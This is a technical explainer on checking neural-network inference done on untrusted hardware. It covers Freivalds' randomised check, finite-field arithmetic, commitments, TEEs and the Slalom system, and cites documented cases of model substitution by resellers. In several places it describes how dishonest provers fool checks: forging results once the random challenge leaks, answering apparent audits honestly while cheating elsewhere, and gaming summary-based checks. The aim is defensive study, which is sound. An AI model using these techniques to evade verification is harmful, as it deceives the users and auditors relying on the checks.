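# Checking neural network layers computed on untrusted hardware with randomised tests and proofs

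## What can go wrong on an untrusted device, and what a check can promise

Verifiable inference is a family of methods for confirming that a computer outside the user's control ran a particular neural network correctly. Inference means using a trained network to produce an output, such as the next word of a reply. The prover is the untrusted device or provider that computes and returns the result, and the verifier is the client, auditor or trusted processor that checks it. A verifier that could easily repeat the whole computation would have had little reason to hand it over. Many of the methods therefore rely on the fact that checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it, provided the verifier may use random numbers and accept a small, known chance of error.

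### Layers, and why people rent the hardware

A neural network is a sequence of steps, or layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights, which are numbers learned in training. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the input (4, 1) becomes (2·4 + 1·1, 0·4 + 3·1) = (9, 3). Non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, sit between the linear layers, because without them the whole stack could be replaced by a single matrix.

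Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words) through a long stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the arithmetic in one block. For B texts of s tokens each, with h numbers representing each token, the products with fixed weights take 24Bsh² operations. The attention products, which multiply two matrices that both depend on the text, take 4Bs²h. The ratio of attention products to fixed-weight products is therefore s/(6h), so with h = 8,192 the two are equal only when each text reaches 49,152 tokens. The distinction matters for checking because a verifier can prepare in advance for a fixed matrix but not for one that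 depends on the prompt.

Matrix products make up nearly all of the arithmetic. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (Mickeler, Lion and colleagues, 2026) reports that they account for 99.43% of the operations in the language model GPT-2 at 8,192 tokens. Softmax, the non-linear step that turns attention scores into proportions, accounts for only 0.56%, though it can take 22% of the running time because graphics processors (GPUs) compute exponentials slowly. A verifier with a modest processor can therefore compute the non-linear steps itself and delegate the matrix products.

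Few users could do all of the computation themselves. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA (2026), which tested it on eight of its GB300 processors. At four bits per weight, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $0.55 million to $1 million for a cluster that can run the model. Users cannot run closed models themselves because the developers keep the weights secret.

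### Ways for a result to be wrong

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, assume a provider that cheats only when cheating is profitable. Such a provider may save money by answering with a smaller model than the customer ordered, or by running the right model at lower precision. Quantisation lowers precision by replacing a model's numbers with integers or with numbers that have fewer bits. A weight in 8 bits takes half the memory of a weight in 16. Quantisation is a normal technique, and Kimi K3 itself uses 4-bit weights, but a provider cheats if it uses fewer bits than it stated. Guo and colleagues also consider overbilling, in which the provider reports more tokens than the model produced. Customers cannot count the tokens themselves when a provider hides the model's intermediate reasoning and charges for it.

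A prover can also save work by skipping layers. A transformer block takes in and outputs vectors of the same length, so the prover can drop a block and pass its input straight to the next one without causing a crash. Leaving out 8 of 80 blocks saves about a tenth of the work. To rule this out, a verifier must check both that each product is correct and that each layer's input came from the layer before.

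An intruder or dishonest employee may instead alter the weights of one layer so that the model misbehaves on certain prompts. Suppose someone changes the 1 in the small matrix above to 5. The input (4, 1) then gives (13, 3) instead of (9, 3), but the input (4, 0) gives (8, 0) either way. A check on outputs can reveal the alteration only on inputs where it changes the result.

A correct output may also be changed on its way back. Many programs reach a model through a router, an intermediary that forwards requests to several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so it holds the whole exchange in readable form. If the client is a coding agent, which executes the model's commands on a developer's machine, an altered command runs with the developer's authority. Anthropic's *Progress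 on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service could also secretly substitute another model to cut costs. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts the traffic through one router, OpenRouter, at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

Hardware and software can also fail by accident. A defective chip can return a wrong sum and report no error. A check that works against deliberate cheating also works against these faults, as long as they occur in a step it checks.

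### Documented cases

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three. To identify the model behind each offer, they used LLMmap, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the three services, the answers to requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

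Benchmark scores were a poor guide to which model was running. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified the right model at all three. Another model sold as "GPT-4o-mini" by one reseller resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B scores within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a test of graduate-level science, and falls 11 points behind only on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues treat an LLMmap match as support for substitution, but not as proof of which model ran or what the operator intended.

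Providers of open models can diverge from the original without any deception. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation in how the model called external tools. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong decoding settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's output. It then found wider differences between outside providers and its own service.

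Anthropic had a comparable problem in a service it runs itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes the company's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. One bug stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, as Karvonen and colleagues recount, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. Nobody identified it for weeks. A test of the linear layers alone would not have caught this bug, because it affected the choice of tokens, which comes after the matrix products.

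### The terms of a guarantee

A check is complete if correct results pass it. Its soundness error is the largest probability that a wrong result passes, whatever the prover does. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) requires that, for any server and any input x, the user accepts a value other than F(x) with probability less than t, where F is the network. The probability comes from the challenge, the random values that the verifier uses and the prover must not know before answering. Freivalds' check, the simplest example, multiplies both sides of a claimed matrix product by a random vector and compares the results. Repeating a check with fresh, independent challenges reduces the error quickly. If one run accepts a wrong result with probability at most one in a thousand, three runs all accept it with probability at most one in a billion.

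Statements this precise need exact arithmetic, but processors normally round when computing neural networks, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. A verifier that required exact equality would reject honest provers.

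One remedy is to compute in a finite field, a finite set of numbers with exact arithmetic, such as the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2 and 5 × 3 is 1. The order in which numbers are added never changes their sum. The model's fractions must first be quantised, or converted to integers, for example by multiplying 0.3 by 256 and rounding to 77. The prime must also be large enough that no value in the computation wraps around. The alternative is to keep the rounded arithmetic and tolerate small differences, but a dishonest prover can then introduce small errors without being detected.

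Two further tools, commitments and trusted execution environments (TEEs), provide trust by means other than checking the arithmetic. A commitment is a short value that binds its author to data, such as weights or a record of a run, before anyone asks a question about that data. A cryptographic hash can serve as a commitment because changing one weight changes the hash, and finding a second set of weights with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A TEE is a part of a processor that is isolated by hardware, even from the machine's own operating system. It can attest which code it runs by producing a digital signature, which a distant user checks with the manufacturer's public key. The user then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Tramèr and Boneh, whose system uses a TEE to check the work of an untrusted GPU beside it, acknowledged that researchers had recently found several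 attacks on Intel's TEE.

### Proved bounds and measured detection rates

A measured detection rate applies only to the servers tested, so it falls short of soundness, which must hold for any server. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their tools on six services of their own, three honest and three with a known substitution, such as GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. A second test, which compares the statistical distribution of the answers, missed 18.67%. The miss rates come from only three substitutions, which the server made no effort to hide. A reseller that recognised LLMmap's questions could send only those to the genuine model, and the miss rate would then not apply to the rest of its traffic.

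Much better measurements have the same limit. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method in which provider and verifier share the random seed that picks the tokens, so honest runs agree on over 98% of them. The method separates 4-bit quantisation from honest service with an AUC above 0.999, using 300 tokens of output. This means that a quantised batch looks more suspicious than an honest one in more than 999 of 1,000 random pairings. The verifier sets the alarm threshold from honest runs on trusted hardware. When those runs came from two kinds of GPU, they varied more, and on one model a small change in the randomness setting became hard to detect.

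Karvonen and colleagues also describe a way to defeat an older group of methods, in which the provider sends a summary of the model's internal values and the verifier recomputes it. The provider can write any text it likes, run the genuine model over that text and send the resulting summary, which gets a perfect score even though the model did not write the reply.

Checking a small random sample of responses can expose a provider that cheats often, but it would almost certainly miss one altered reply among billions. Guo and colleagues have the provider prove only a few randomly chosen responses. They assume that it cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot tell an auditor from a customer. In their worked example, a test that catches 1% of bad responses and never accuses an honest provider needs about 3,000 audited requests to expose the cheating with 95% probability. That is a small number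 for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

Even a proved bound holds only if the challenge stays unpredictable and the software implements the mathematics correctly, and it covers only the steps that are checked. Some bounds also assume that the prover cannot solve certain hard problems, such as finding two inputs with the same hash. Merbaum and colleagues' bound for matrix products does not need this kind of assumption, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

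### What the verifier holds

A verifier that has the weights can check any layer by recomputing it. If the weights are public, as in the setting of Merbaum and colleagues, anyone can also redo the calculations that prepare the check, so the preparation doesn't require trusting anyone else. The drawback is that the weights are large.

A precomputed fingerprint of the weights takes less storage than the weights themselves. In Slalom, the fingerprint is the product of each weight matrix with a secret random vector. For the image classifier VGG16, it reduces what the verifier must store from 550 megabytes to 36. Whoever computes the fingerprint needs the correct weights at the time, and the vector must stay secret afterwards, because a prover that learned it could construct wrong results that pass the check.

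The verifier may also have only a commitment to the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider publishes a hash of the model's parameters and attaches to each reply a proof that those parameters produced it, without revealing them. FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, is a proof system of this kind for large language models. The commitment ties the provider to one model but doesn't show which model it is. A provider that commits to a cheaper model than the one it advertises can still give a valid proof for every reply, so somebody has to check that the hash belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can do this for open weights by recomputing the hash, but secret weights require an auditor with access to them or tests of the committed model's behaviour.

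Whether the verifier has a copy of the weights, a fingerprint or a commitment, it compares outputs with those of a reference model, the F in the definition of soundness. If someone poisoned the training data, or altered the weights before the verifier obtained any of these, the tampered model is the reference and its outputs always pass. A false statement from an untampered model also passes if the provider ran the model correctly. If a router rewrites the prompt before it reaches the provider, the provider can compute F correctly on the wrong prompt, and the user will notice only if the check starts from the prompt as the user sent it.

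## Freivalds' check on a single altered layer

Rūsiņš Freivalds published his test of matrix products in 1977. For a linear layer, it checks the product of an input matrix X and the weight matrix W. Each row of X is one input, such as the numbers that represent one token, and the same row of the product is the output for that input. The prover returns a matrix Y, which should equal XW. The verifier draws a vector s of random numbers, one for each column of Y, and accepts if Ys equals X(Ws).

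The verifier saves computation by first multiplying W by s, which gives a single column of numbers, and then multiplying X by that column, so it never multiplies X by W. The check is complete, meaning that a correct result always passes, because (XW)s equals X(Ws) for every s.

### A worked example

All arithmetic in this example is modulo 101, so every number lies between 0 and 100. The true weight matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Someone has altered the last weight on the device, so the device's second row is (3, 5). The verifier sends two inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 0), which form the rows of X.

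For the first input, the correct output is (1·1 + 1·3, 1·2 + 1·4) = (4, 6). The device computes (1·1 + 1·3, 1·2 + 1·5) = (4, 7). For the second input, the true and altered weights both give (2, 4).

Suppose the verifier draws s = (5, 9). From the true weights it computes Ws, whose entries are 1·5 + 2·9 = 23 and 3·5 + 4·9 = 51. It then multiplies each input by Ws and each returned output by s:

| Input | Correct output | Returned output | Returned output times s | Input times Ws |
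|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 6) | (4, 7) | 4·5 + 7·9 = 83 | 1·23 + 1·51 = 74 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 2·5 + 4·9 = 46 | 2·23 + 0·51 = 46 |

Since 83 differs from 74, the verifier rejects. It also learns which input has the wrong output, because each position in the comparison belongs to one input.

The difference, 83 − 74 = 9, is the second entry of s, because the device's answer is too large by 1 in its second number and the check multiplies that error by that entry. Any s with a non-zero second entry would have revealed the error. Of the 101² = 10,201 possible vectors, 101 have a zero there, so the chance of missing this error is exactly 1 in 101.

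### Why a wrong product rarely passes

The same reasoning works for any error. Let D = Y − XW be the matrix of errors. The verifier doesn't compute D, but Ys equals X(Ws) exactly when Ds is zero in every position. If Y is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry. Take a row d of D that contains one, and call the non-zero entry dⱼ. For Y to pass, this row must satisfy

d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ = 0.

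Now suppose the verifier draws sⱼ last. By then the other terms add up to a fixed number c, and the equation becomes dⱼsⱼ = −c. In a finite field this has exactly one solution, because every non-zero number has an inverse. If the verifier draws each entry of s uniformly from a set S of field elements, sⱼ takes that value with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/|S|, the bound that Tramèr and Boneh use. This bound holds however the prover chose its errors, as long as it chose them without knowing s.

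The modulus has to be prime to guarantee that the inverse exists. Modulo 100, an error of 50 multiplied by any even number gives zero, so the check would miss it half of the time. The verifier should also reject any returned number outside the range 0 to 100. Otherwise the device could return 105 instead of 4 and pass the check, because the two are equal modulo 101.

A single altered weight is as hard to catch as an error can be. It changes only one column of XW, so the check misses it exactly when the corresponding entry of s is zero. Larger errors are usually easier to catch. If D has r linearly independent rows, s must satisfy r separate equations to pass, which happens with probability at most 1/pʳ when the verifier draws s from the whole field of p elements. With p = 101, two such rows reduce the probability to at most 1 in 10,201. A device that runs a different model will normally produce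 many more.

### Larger sets and repeated trials

Freivalds originally drew each entry of s from just 0 and 1. According to *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), this version works over any ring, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, even if it lacks multiplicative inverses. Its soundness error can be as high as 1/2. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives an example in which the error matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The check misses this error when s is (0, 0), or when s is (1, 1) because the two entries cancel, and detects it when s is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

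After k independent trials, each with a fresh s, a wrong result passes them all with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ. With entries of 0 and 1, 20 trials lower this bound to one in 1,048,576. Modulo 101, three trials give a similar bound of one in 1,030,301. Modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, a single trial gives about one in 2.1 billion. Drawing from a large set therefore usually takes less computation than repeating the test, although trials with 0 and 1 have the small advantage of needing only additions.

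If the computation has to use a small prime p, the verifier can still draw s from a larger field that contains the integers modulo p. Each element of this field is a list of ℓ such integers, with a suitable rule for multiplying lists. *Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication* (2017) gives the error as 1/p^ℓ. With ℓ = 3 and p = 101, one trial is as strong as three that draw s from the integers modulo p.

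The verifier can also use much less randomness by drawing a single number t instead of n numbers and setting s = (1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹). Each row of errors then becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, and a non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most n − 1 roots. The soundness error therefore rises to (n − 1)/|S|, which is about one in 524,000 for n = 4,096 and the prime 2³¹ − 1.

These bounds apply to each wrong result separately. If a device returned 1,000 wrong results and each was checked with a single trial modulo 101, the verifier would accept about 10 on average and catch the other 990 or so.

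### Wrong outputs and wrong weights

In the example, the second output passes because it is correct. The input (2, 0) multiplies the altered row by zero, so the altered weight does not affect the output. If the verifier had sent only this input, no choice of s would have revealed the alteration.

More generally, the input (a, b) produces an error of (0, b), which is zero whenever b is zero. Zeros are common in some networks because linear layers often follow a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. An intruder could therefore alter weights that matter only for rare inputs. The check would pass every time until such an input arrived, and would then catch the wrong output with its usual probability. This is enough for a user who only wants correct outputs, but not for an auditor who needs to know that the device stores the right weights.

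The auditor could add random inputs of its own. If b is random modulo 101, it is non-zero with probability 100/101, and the altered weight then affects the output. But the device could keep a correct copy of the weights for requests that look like tests, so passing would still show only that the device answered those requests correctly.

If the intruder had also changed the verifier's copy of the weights, Ws would be (23, 60) instead of (23, 51). The first comparison would then be 83 against 83, so the altered output would pass.

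### Why the challenge must stay hidden

Suppose the device learns s = (5, 9) before it answers. For the first input it can return (13, 1) instead of (4, 6). Both numbers are wrong, but 13·5 + 1·9 = 74, so the output passes. The errors, +9 and −5, cancel when the check multiplies them by 5 and 9.

The device can make other forgeries by choosing the first number freely and solving for the second. If the first is 0, the second must be 98, because 98·9 = 882, which is 74 modulo 101. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the device could choose 4,095 of them freely and use the last one to balance the sum. Knowing just two entries of s is enough to forge a result, because errors in the two corresponding outputs can cancel each other. If the device can predict the random number generator used to choose s, it can do the same without a leak.

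One solution is to fix the answer before drawing the challenge. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) does this with what it calls a frozen candidate when it applies Freivalds' check to matrix products computed on a GPU. The protected verifier records the GPU's answer, then derives secret random vectors tied to that record. The error matrix therefore cannot depend on the vectors, which is what the proof requires. The verifier could even publish s after the device commits to its answer, as long as it never reused s.

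The other solution is to draw s in advance and keep it secret, as Slalom does inside its TEE. The verifier can then compute Ws before any input arrives and use it many times.

### Counting the work

According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, multiplying an M by K matrix by a K by N matrix takes M·N·K multiplications, each followed by an addition, because each entry of the result is a sum of K products. For square matrices with n rows and columns, that is n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check needs three matrix-vector products, Ws, X(Ws) and Ys. Each takes n² multiplications, so the check takes 3n², which is fewer by a factor of n/3. At n = 4,096, a common layer width, the full product takes about 68.7 billion multiplications and the check about 50.3 million, which is 1,365 times fewer.

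For the same 50.3 million multiplications, the verifier could instead recompute randomly chosen entries of Y. Each entry takes 4,096 multiplications, so the verifier could check 12,288 of the 16.8 million entries. If just one entry were wrong, this would detect the error with probability 1 in 1,365. Freivalds' check modulo 2³¹ − 1 would miss the same error with probability about 1 in 2.1 billion, because every entry of Y contributes to the comparison.

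The saving depends on checking many inputs together. For one input vector, as Merbaum and colleagues point out, checking the result takes as much work as computing it. The products xW and Ws each take n² multiplications. This case is common because a language model generates its reply one token at a time, so within a single conversation each layer receives one new vector per step.

The verifier can avoid this by computing Ws beforehand, because the weights don't change between requests. For each input, it then only has to multiply x by Ws and y by s, which takes 2n multiplications in total. The table below gives the counts for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

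| Inputs checked together | Multiplications to compute the outputs | Check, including Ws | Saving | Check, with Ws ready | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | none | 8,192 | 2,048 times |
| 32 | 537 million | 17.0 million | 32 times | 262,144 | 2,048 times |
| 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 50.3 million | 1,365 times | 33.6 million | 2,048 times |

If the verifier has to compute Ws each time, the check reduces the work for a small batch by a factor of roughly the batch size. If Ws is precomputed, the factor is n/2 for any batch size.

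Counts of multiplications overstate the time saved, because a processor also has to fetch the numbers from memory. NVIDIA's guide estimates that its V100, an older GPU, can do about 139 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to load one byte. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices involves about 1,365 operations for each byte moved, so arithmetic limits the speed. The check reads the same three matrices but does only about one operation per byte, so memory access limits its speed. These figures suggest that the check would take about a tenth as long as the product if the verifier also used a V100. Repeated trials would add little time, because the verifier can multiply each matrix by several random vectors while reading it from memory once. Preparing Ws in advance also saves time, because the verifier no longer has to read the weights for each check.

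### Whether a check needs randomness

A check with no random choices would have no soundness error and no challenge to hide, but fixing a few test vectors in advance fails for the same reason that leaking s does. If the verifier uses fewer than n fixed vectors, some non-zero row of errors gives zero against all of them, and a prover that knows the vectors can add that row to a correct answer. With n independent vectors no such row exists, but the verifier then does as much work as computing the product.

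*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) extends this argument to a broad class of deterministic methods that test whether fixed combinations of the errors are zero. The tests form a system of linear equations in the n² entries of the error matrix, and if there are too few equations, some non-zero error satisfies them all. The paper shows that these methods cannot be faster than matrix multiplication if they compute each of their smaller products separately.

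Deterministic checks exist for results with few errors. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (Künnemann, 2018) gives one for integer matrices that takes close to n² steps if at most n entries are wrong. The hard case is a result with many errors that cancel one another. Bennett and colleagues give a faster method when the number of errors is larger but still well below n². Their motivating example is a correct product that a noisy connection has corrupted in a few places, but a dishonest prover can introduce any number of errors.

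Künnemann also mentions a deterministic check that needs only about n² operations on integers, but the integers are enormous. In the example, s = (1, 1000) with ordinary integers gives 6,004 for the output (4, 6) and 1,013 for the forgery (13, 1). Two different pairs of numbers below 1,000 can never give the same total, so cancellation is impossible. But a row of n numbers needs powers up to 1000ⁿ⁻¹, and arithmetic on numbers that long takes time roughly proportional to n, which brings the total time back to about n³.

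Chen's paper of November 2026 settles the question for real numbers. It proves that a deterministic check that is right for all real matrices has the same exponent as the matrix product itself. This exponent is written ω, and the fastest way to multiply two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps. The proof assumes a machine that computes with real numbers exactly and counts each arithmetic operation or comparison as one step.

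The proof, whose core a generative AI system developed, turns any such check into a way to multiply:

1. Take a check that needs at most T steps. In some small region of inputs A and B, every correct triple (A, B, AB) follows the same path through the check's comparisons. Along that path, certain computed values come out as zero.
2. Any nearby answer that also makes those values zero follows the same path, so the check accepts it. Because the check is never wrong, the answer must be AB. The zero conditions therefore determine the product.
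3. Change A slightly to A + tU and B to B + uV, where t and u are small numbers. The new product is AB + tUB + uAV + tuUV. The coefficient of tu is UV, a product of two matrices that one can choose freely.
4. Calculus can extract this coefficient from the zero conditions, which take about T steps to evaluate. The result is a scheme that approximates UV as closely as desired and uses at most 30T products of entries, or rather of weighted sums of entries. A known theorem then converts approximate schemes of this kind into exact ones with the same exponent.

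If the check tests whether (c − ab)² is zero, for example, differentiating the condition in step 4 gives only 0 = 0. Chen avoids this by perturbing the conditions slightly and then letting the perturbation tend to zero.

The value of ω was unknown until 2026. It had to be at least 2, since a product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The best upper bound before the autumn was 2.371339, according to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026). OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an independent proof with an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the matching lower bound, which puts ω at exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the preprint's main theorem covers every field, including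 the integers modulo a prime. OpenAI's proof of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4*, rebuilt the Lean proof independently, and two checking programs accepted it.

OpenAI's lower bound implies that the computation needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows at least as fast as n^(9/4), while the computation for Freivalds' check grows as n². The ratio between them therefore grows at least as fast as n^(1/4), a rate at which it doubles when the matrices become 16 times as wide. If ω had been 2, checking a product of very large matrices might have saved little over computing it, and a deterministic check might have been almost as fast as Freivalds'. For real matrices, Chen combines the theorem with OpenAI's lower bound to get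 the same gap between deterministic and randomised checks.

Very little randomness is enough to close that gap. A verifier could remove b random bits from a check by trying all 2ᵇ possibilities, which takes 2ᵇ times as many steps. Since a deterministic check takes about n^(1/4) times n² steps, a check that takes about n² steps needs at least about (log₂ n)/4 random bits. The single-number challenge described earlier needs about log₂ n bits for an error probability of one half.

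Chen's theorem doesn't cover arithmetic modulo a fixed prime, which the worked example uses. Chen lists that case as open, so a fast deterministic check might still exist there. The theorem's constants are also too loose to be informative at practical sizes. Combined with the lower bound that OpenAI's preprint gives for each fixed size, the theorem implies that a deterministic check takes at least n^(9/4)/30 steps, or about 4.5 million for n = 4,096. Freivalds' check takes about 6n² steps including additions, or 100 million for the same n. The deterministic minimum exceeds the number of steps in Freivalds' check only when n is above about a billion.

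### What products cost on actual hardware

The new exponent has not changed the amount of computation in a prover's matrix products. In practice, GPUs use the ordinary method, which takes 68.7 billion multiplications for n = 4,096, or a slight improvement on it. Maier reports the preprint's lower bound for a fixed size as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, though the Lean proof does not cover the exact constant. For n = 4,096 this is about 67 million, only a third more than the check's 50.3 million. If a GPU could reach that limit, there would be little reason to prefer checking to recomputing.

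Fast matrix multiplication methods divide each matrix into blocks. Strassen's method of 1969, the oldest, uses four blocks per matrix and computes the result with seven products of blocks instead of eight. Applying the method again to each of those products, down to single numbers, gives a running time exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* also repeats a fixed block scheme, with an exponent as close to 9/4 as desired.

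Saving multiplications requires extra additions and intermediate matrices. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *FalconGEMM* that writing these matrices to memory and reading them back can cancel the gain. Ordinary multiplication is also hard to beat because manufacturers have tuned their libraries to run close to the hardware's peak speed. The *FalconGEMM* system, which chooses among many block schemes and reduces memory traffic, ran 7.59% to 17.85% faster than standard libraries on large language model workloads. One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, a saving of the same order.

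Strassen's method also needs much larger matrices to save time in practice than it does in theory. By operation count alone, it beats standard multiplication from n = 16 upwards. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) collects earlier implementations on ordinary processors and GPUs, where the first speedups appeared at sizes between 896 and 20,000, and notes that the matrix products in deep learning are not always that large.

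Even a prover that used Strassen's method at every level of recursion would need 7¹² multiplications for n = 4,096, or about 13.8 billion, which is 275 times as many as the verifier needs for Freivalds' check.

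## Slalom: a trusted processor checking an untrusted GPU

In Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2018, the verifier is an enclave on the same server as the prover. An enclave is a program that runs in memory protected by a TEE. A remote client checks the enclave's attestation, opens an encrypted connection to it and sends an input, such as a photograph to classify. The enclave delegates the linear layers to the server's untrusted GPU and checks every result.

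The enclave could run the whole network itself, but slowly. On Tramèr and Boneh's test machine, the small image classifier MobileNet processed 16 images per second in the enclave and 900 on the GPU. The processor also had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, less than the 550 megabytes that the weights of VGG16 take up.

Slalom puts the verifier next to the GPU because the check needs the inputs and outputs of every linear layer. For VGG16, these total over 50 megabytes per image, which Tramèr and Boneh considered too much to send over a network.

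### One image, layer by layer

Freivalds' check needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom works with integers. An image passes through the network as follows:

1. The enclave multiplies each number in the input by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds it to an integer. The weights have already gone through the same conversion.
2. The GPU multiplies the input x by the layer's weight matrix W and returns the result y.
3. The enclave applies Freivalds' check to y, modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3 = 16,777,213. If the check fails, the enclave stops and returns no answer.
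4. The enclave divides y by 256, rounds again and applies the non-linear step. The result is the input to the next layer, and the process repeats from step 2.

For example, a weight of 0.3 becomes 77 and an input of 1.2 becomes 307. Their product is 23,639, which becomes 92 after division by 256 and rounding. The 92 represents 92/256, or about 0.359, close to the true product of 0.36. Rounding has to come after the check because it is not linear.

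The prime is just below 2²⁴ because 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every integer up to 2²⁴ exactly. The GPU can therefore use its normal floating-point circuits and still return exact integers, as long as no value exceeds 2²⁴. With a factor of 256, the values stayed within this limit in the models Tramèr and Boneh evaluated. VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, fell from 71.0% to 70.6%, and no model they measured lost more than half a percentage point.

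The non-linear steps make up only about 1.5% of VGG16's computation on a single processor thread, so the enclave can do them itself. It therefore has the correct input to every layer, and the GPU cannot skip a layer or use a different input undetected. If the image doesn't need to be hidden from the GPU, the two processors don't have to take turns. The GPU can run the whole network and then send the outputs of all the linear layers to the enclave, which checks them in order.

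The check detects anything on the GPU that makes a layer's output wrong, such as an altered weight, a lower precision, a smaller model or a defective chip, but it does not detect weights substituted before the enclave receives them. In Tramèr and Boneh's protocol, the enclave therefore sends the client a commitment to the weights along with the answer, and the client still has to check that the commitment matches the advertised model.

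### The secret pair

Because images often arrive one at a time, Slalom's enclave computes Ws in advance and keeps s and Ws secret. Checking a layer then takes |x| + |y| multiplications, where |x| and |y| are the numbers of input and output entries.

The enclave can then discard the weights. Ws has one entry for each input to the layer, and VGG16's linear layers have 9.1 million inputs in total. At four bytes each, the entries take up 36 megabytes, which fits in the protected memory. A second trial needs a second fingerprint of the same size. The enclave can use the same s for every layer, so it stores s only once per trial.

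Most layers in an image classifier are convolutions. A convolution slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each filter produces one output channel, roughly a filtered copy of the image. Every output is a weighted sum of inputs, so the layer is linear and Freivalds' check applies to it.

For example, a layer with 56 by 56 positions, 256 input channels and 256 three-by-three filters has 802,816 numbers in its input and the same number in its output. Each output number takes 3·3·256 = 2,304 multiplications, so the whole layer takes 1.85 billion.

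Even without preparation, the enclave can check this layer with about 8.6 million multiplications, 215 times fewer than the layer itself takes. It draws one random number per filter and uses these to combine the 256 filters into one. It then applies the combined filter to the input and compares the result with the same combination of the GPU's output channels. This saves work for a single image because the layer applies each filter at 3,136 positions, while the enclave combines the filters only once.

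In the precomputed pair, s has a random entry for each of the 802,816 output numbers, and Ws has an entry for each input number. The check takes 1.6 million multiplications, 1,152 times fewer than computing the layer.

### The chance of error for a whole network

Slalom draws each entry of s from the integers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, a set S of about 2²⁰ values, and runs two trials per layer. The bound of 1/|S|ᵏ for k trials is then 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

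A single trial with 2⁴⁰ possible values per entry would give the same bound, but it would be awkward to compute because the enclave uses 64-bit floating-point numbers. These are exact for integers up to 2⁵³, and the product of a 24-bit and a 40-bit number can exceed that. With the smaller set, each product stays below 2⁴³, so the enclave can add up 1,024 of them before it has to reduce the sum modulo the prime.

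Now suppose the enclave accepts a wrong final answer from a network with n linear layers. The non-linear steps are correct because the enclave computed them, so at least one linear layer must have had a wrong output that passed. For any given layer, the probability of this is at most 1/|S|ᵏ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The soundness error for the whole network is therefore at most

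n/|S|ᵏ.

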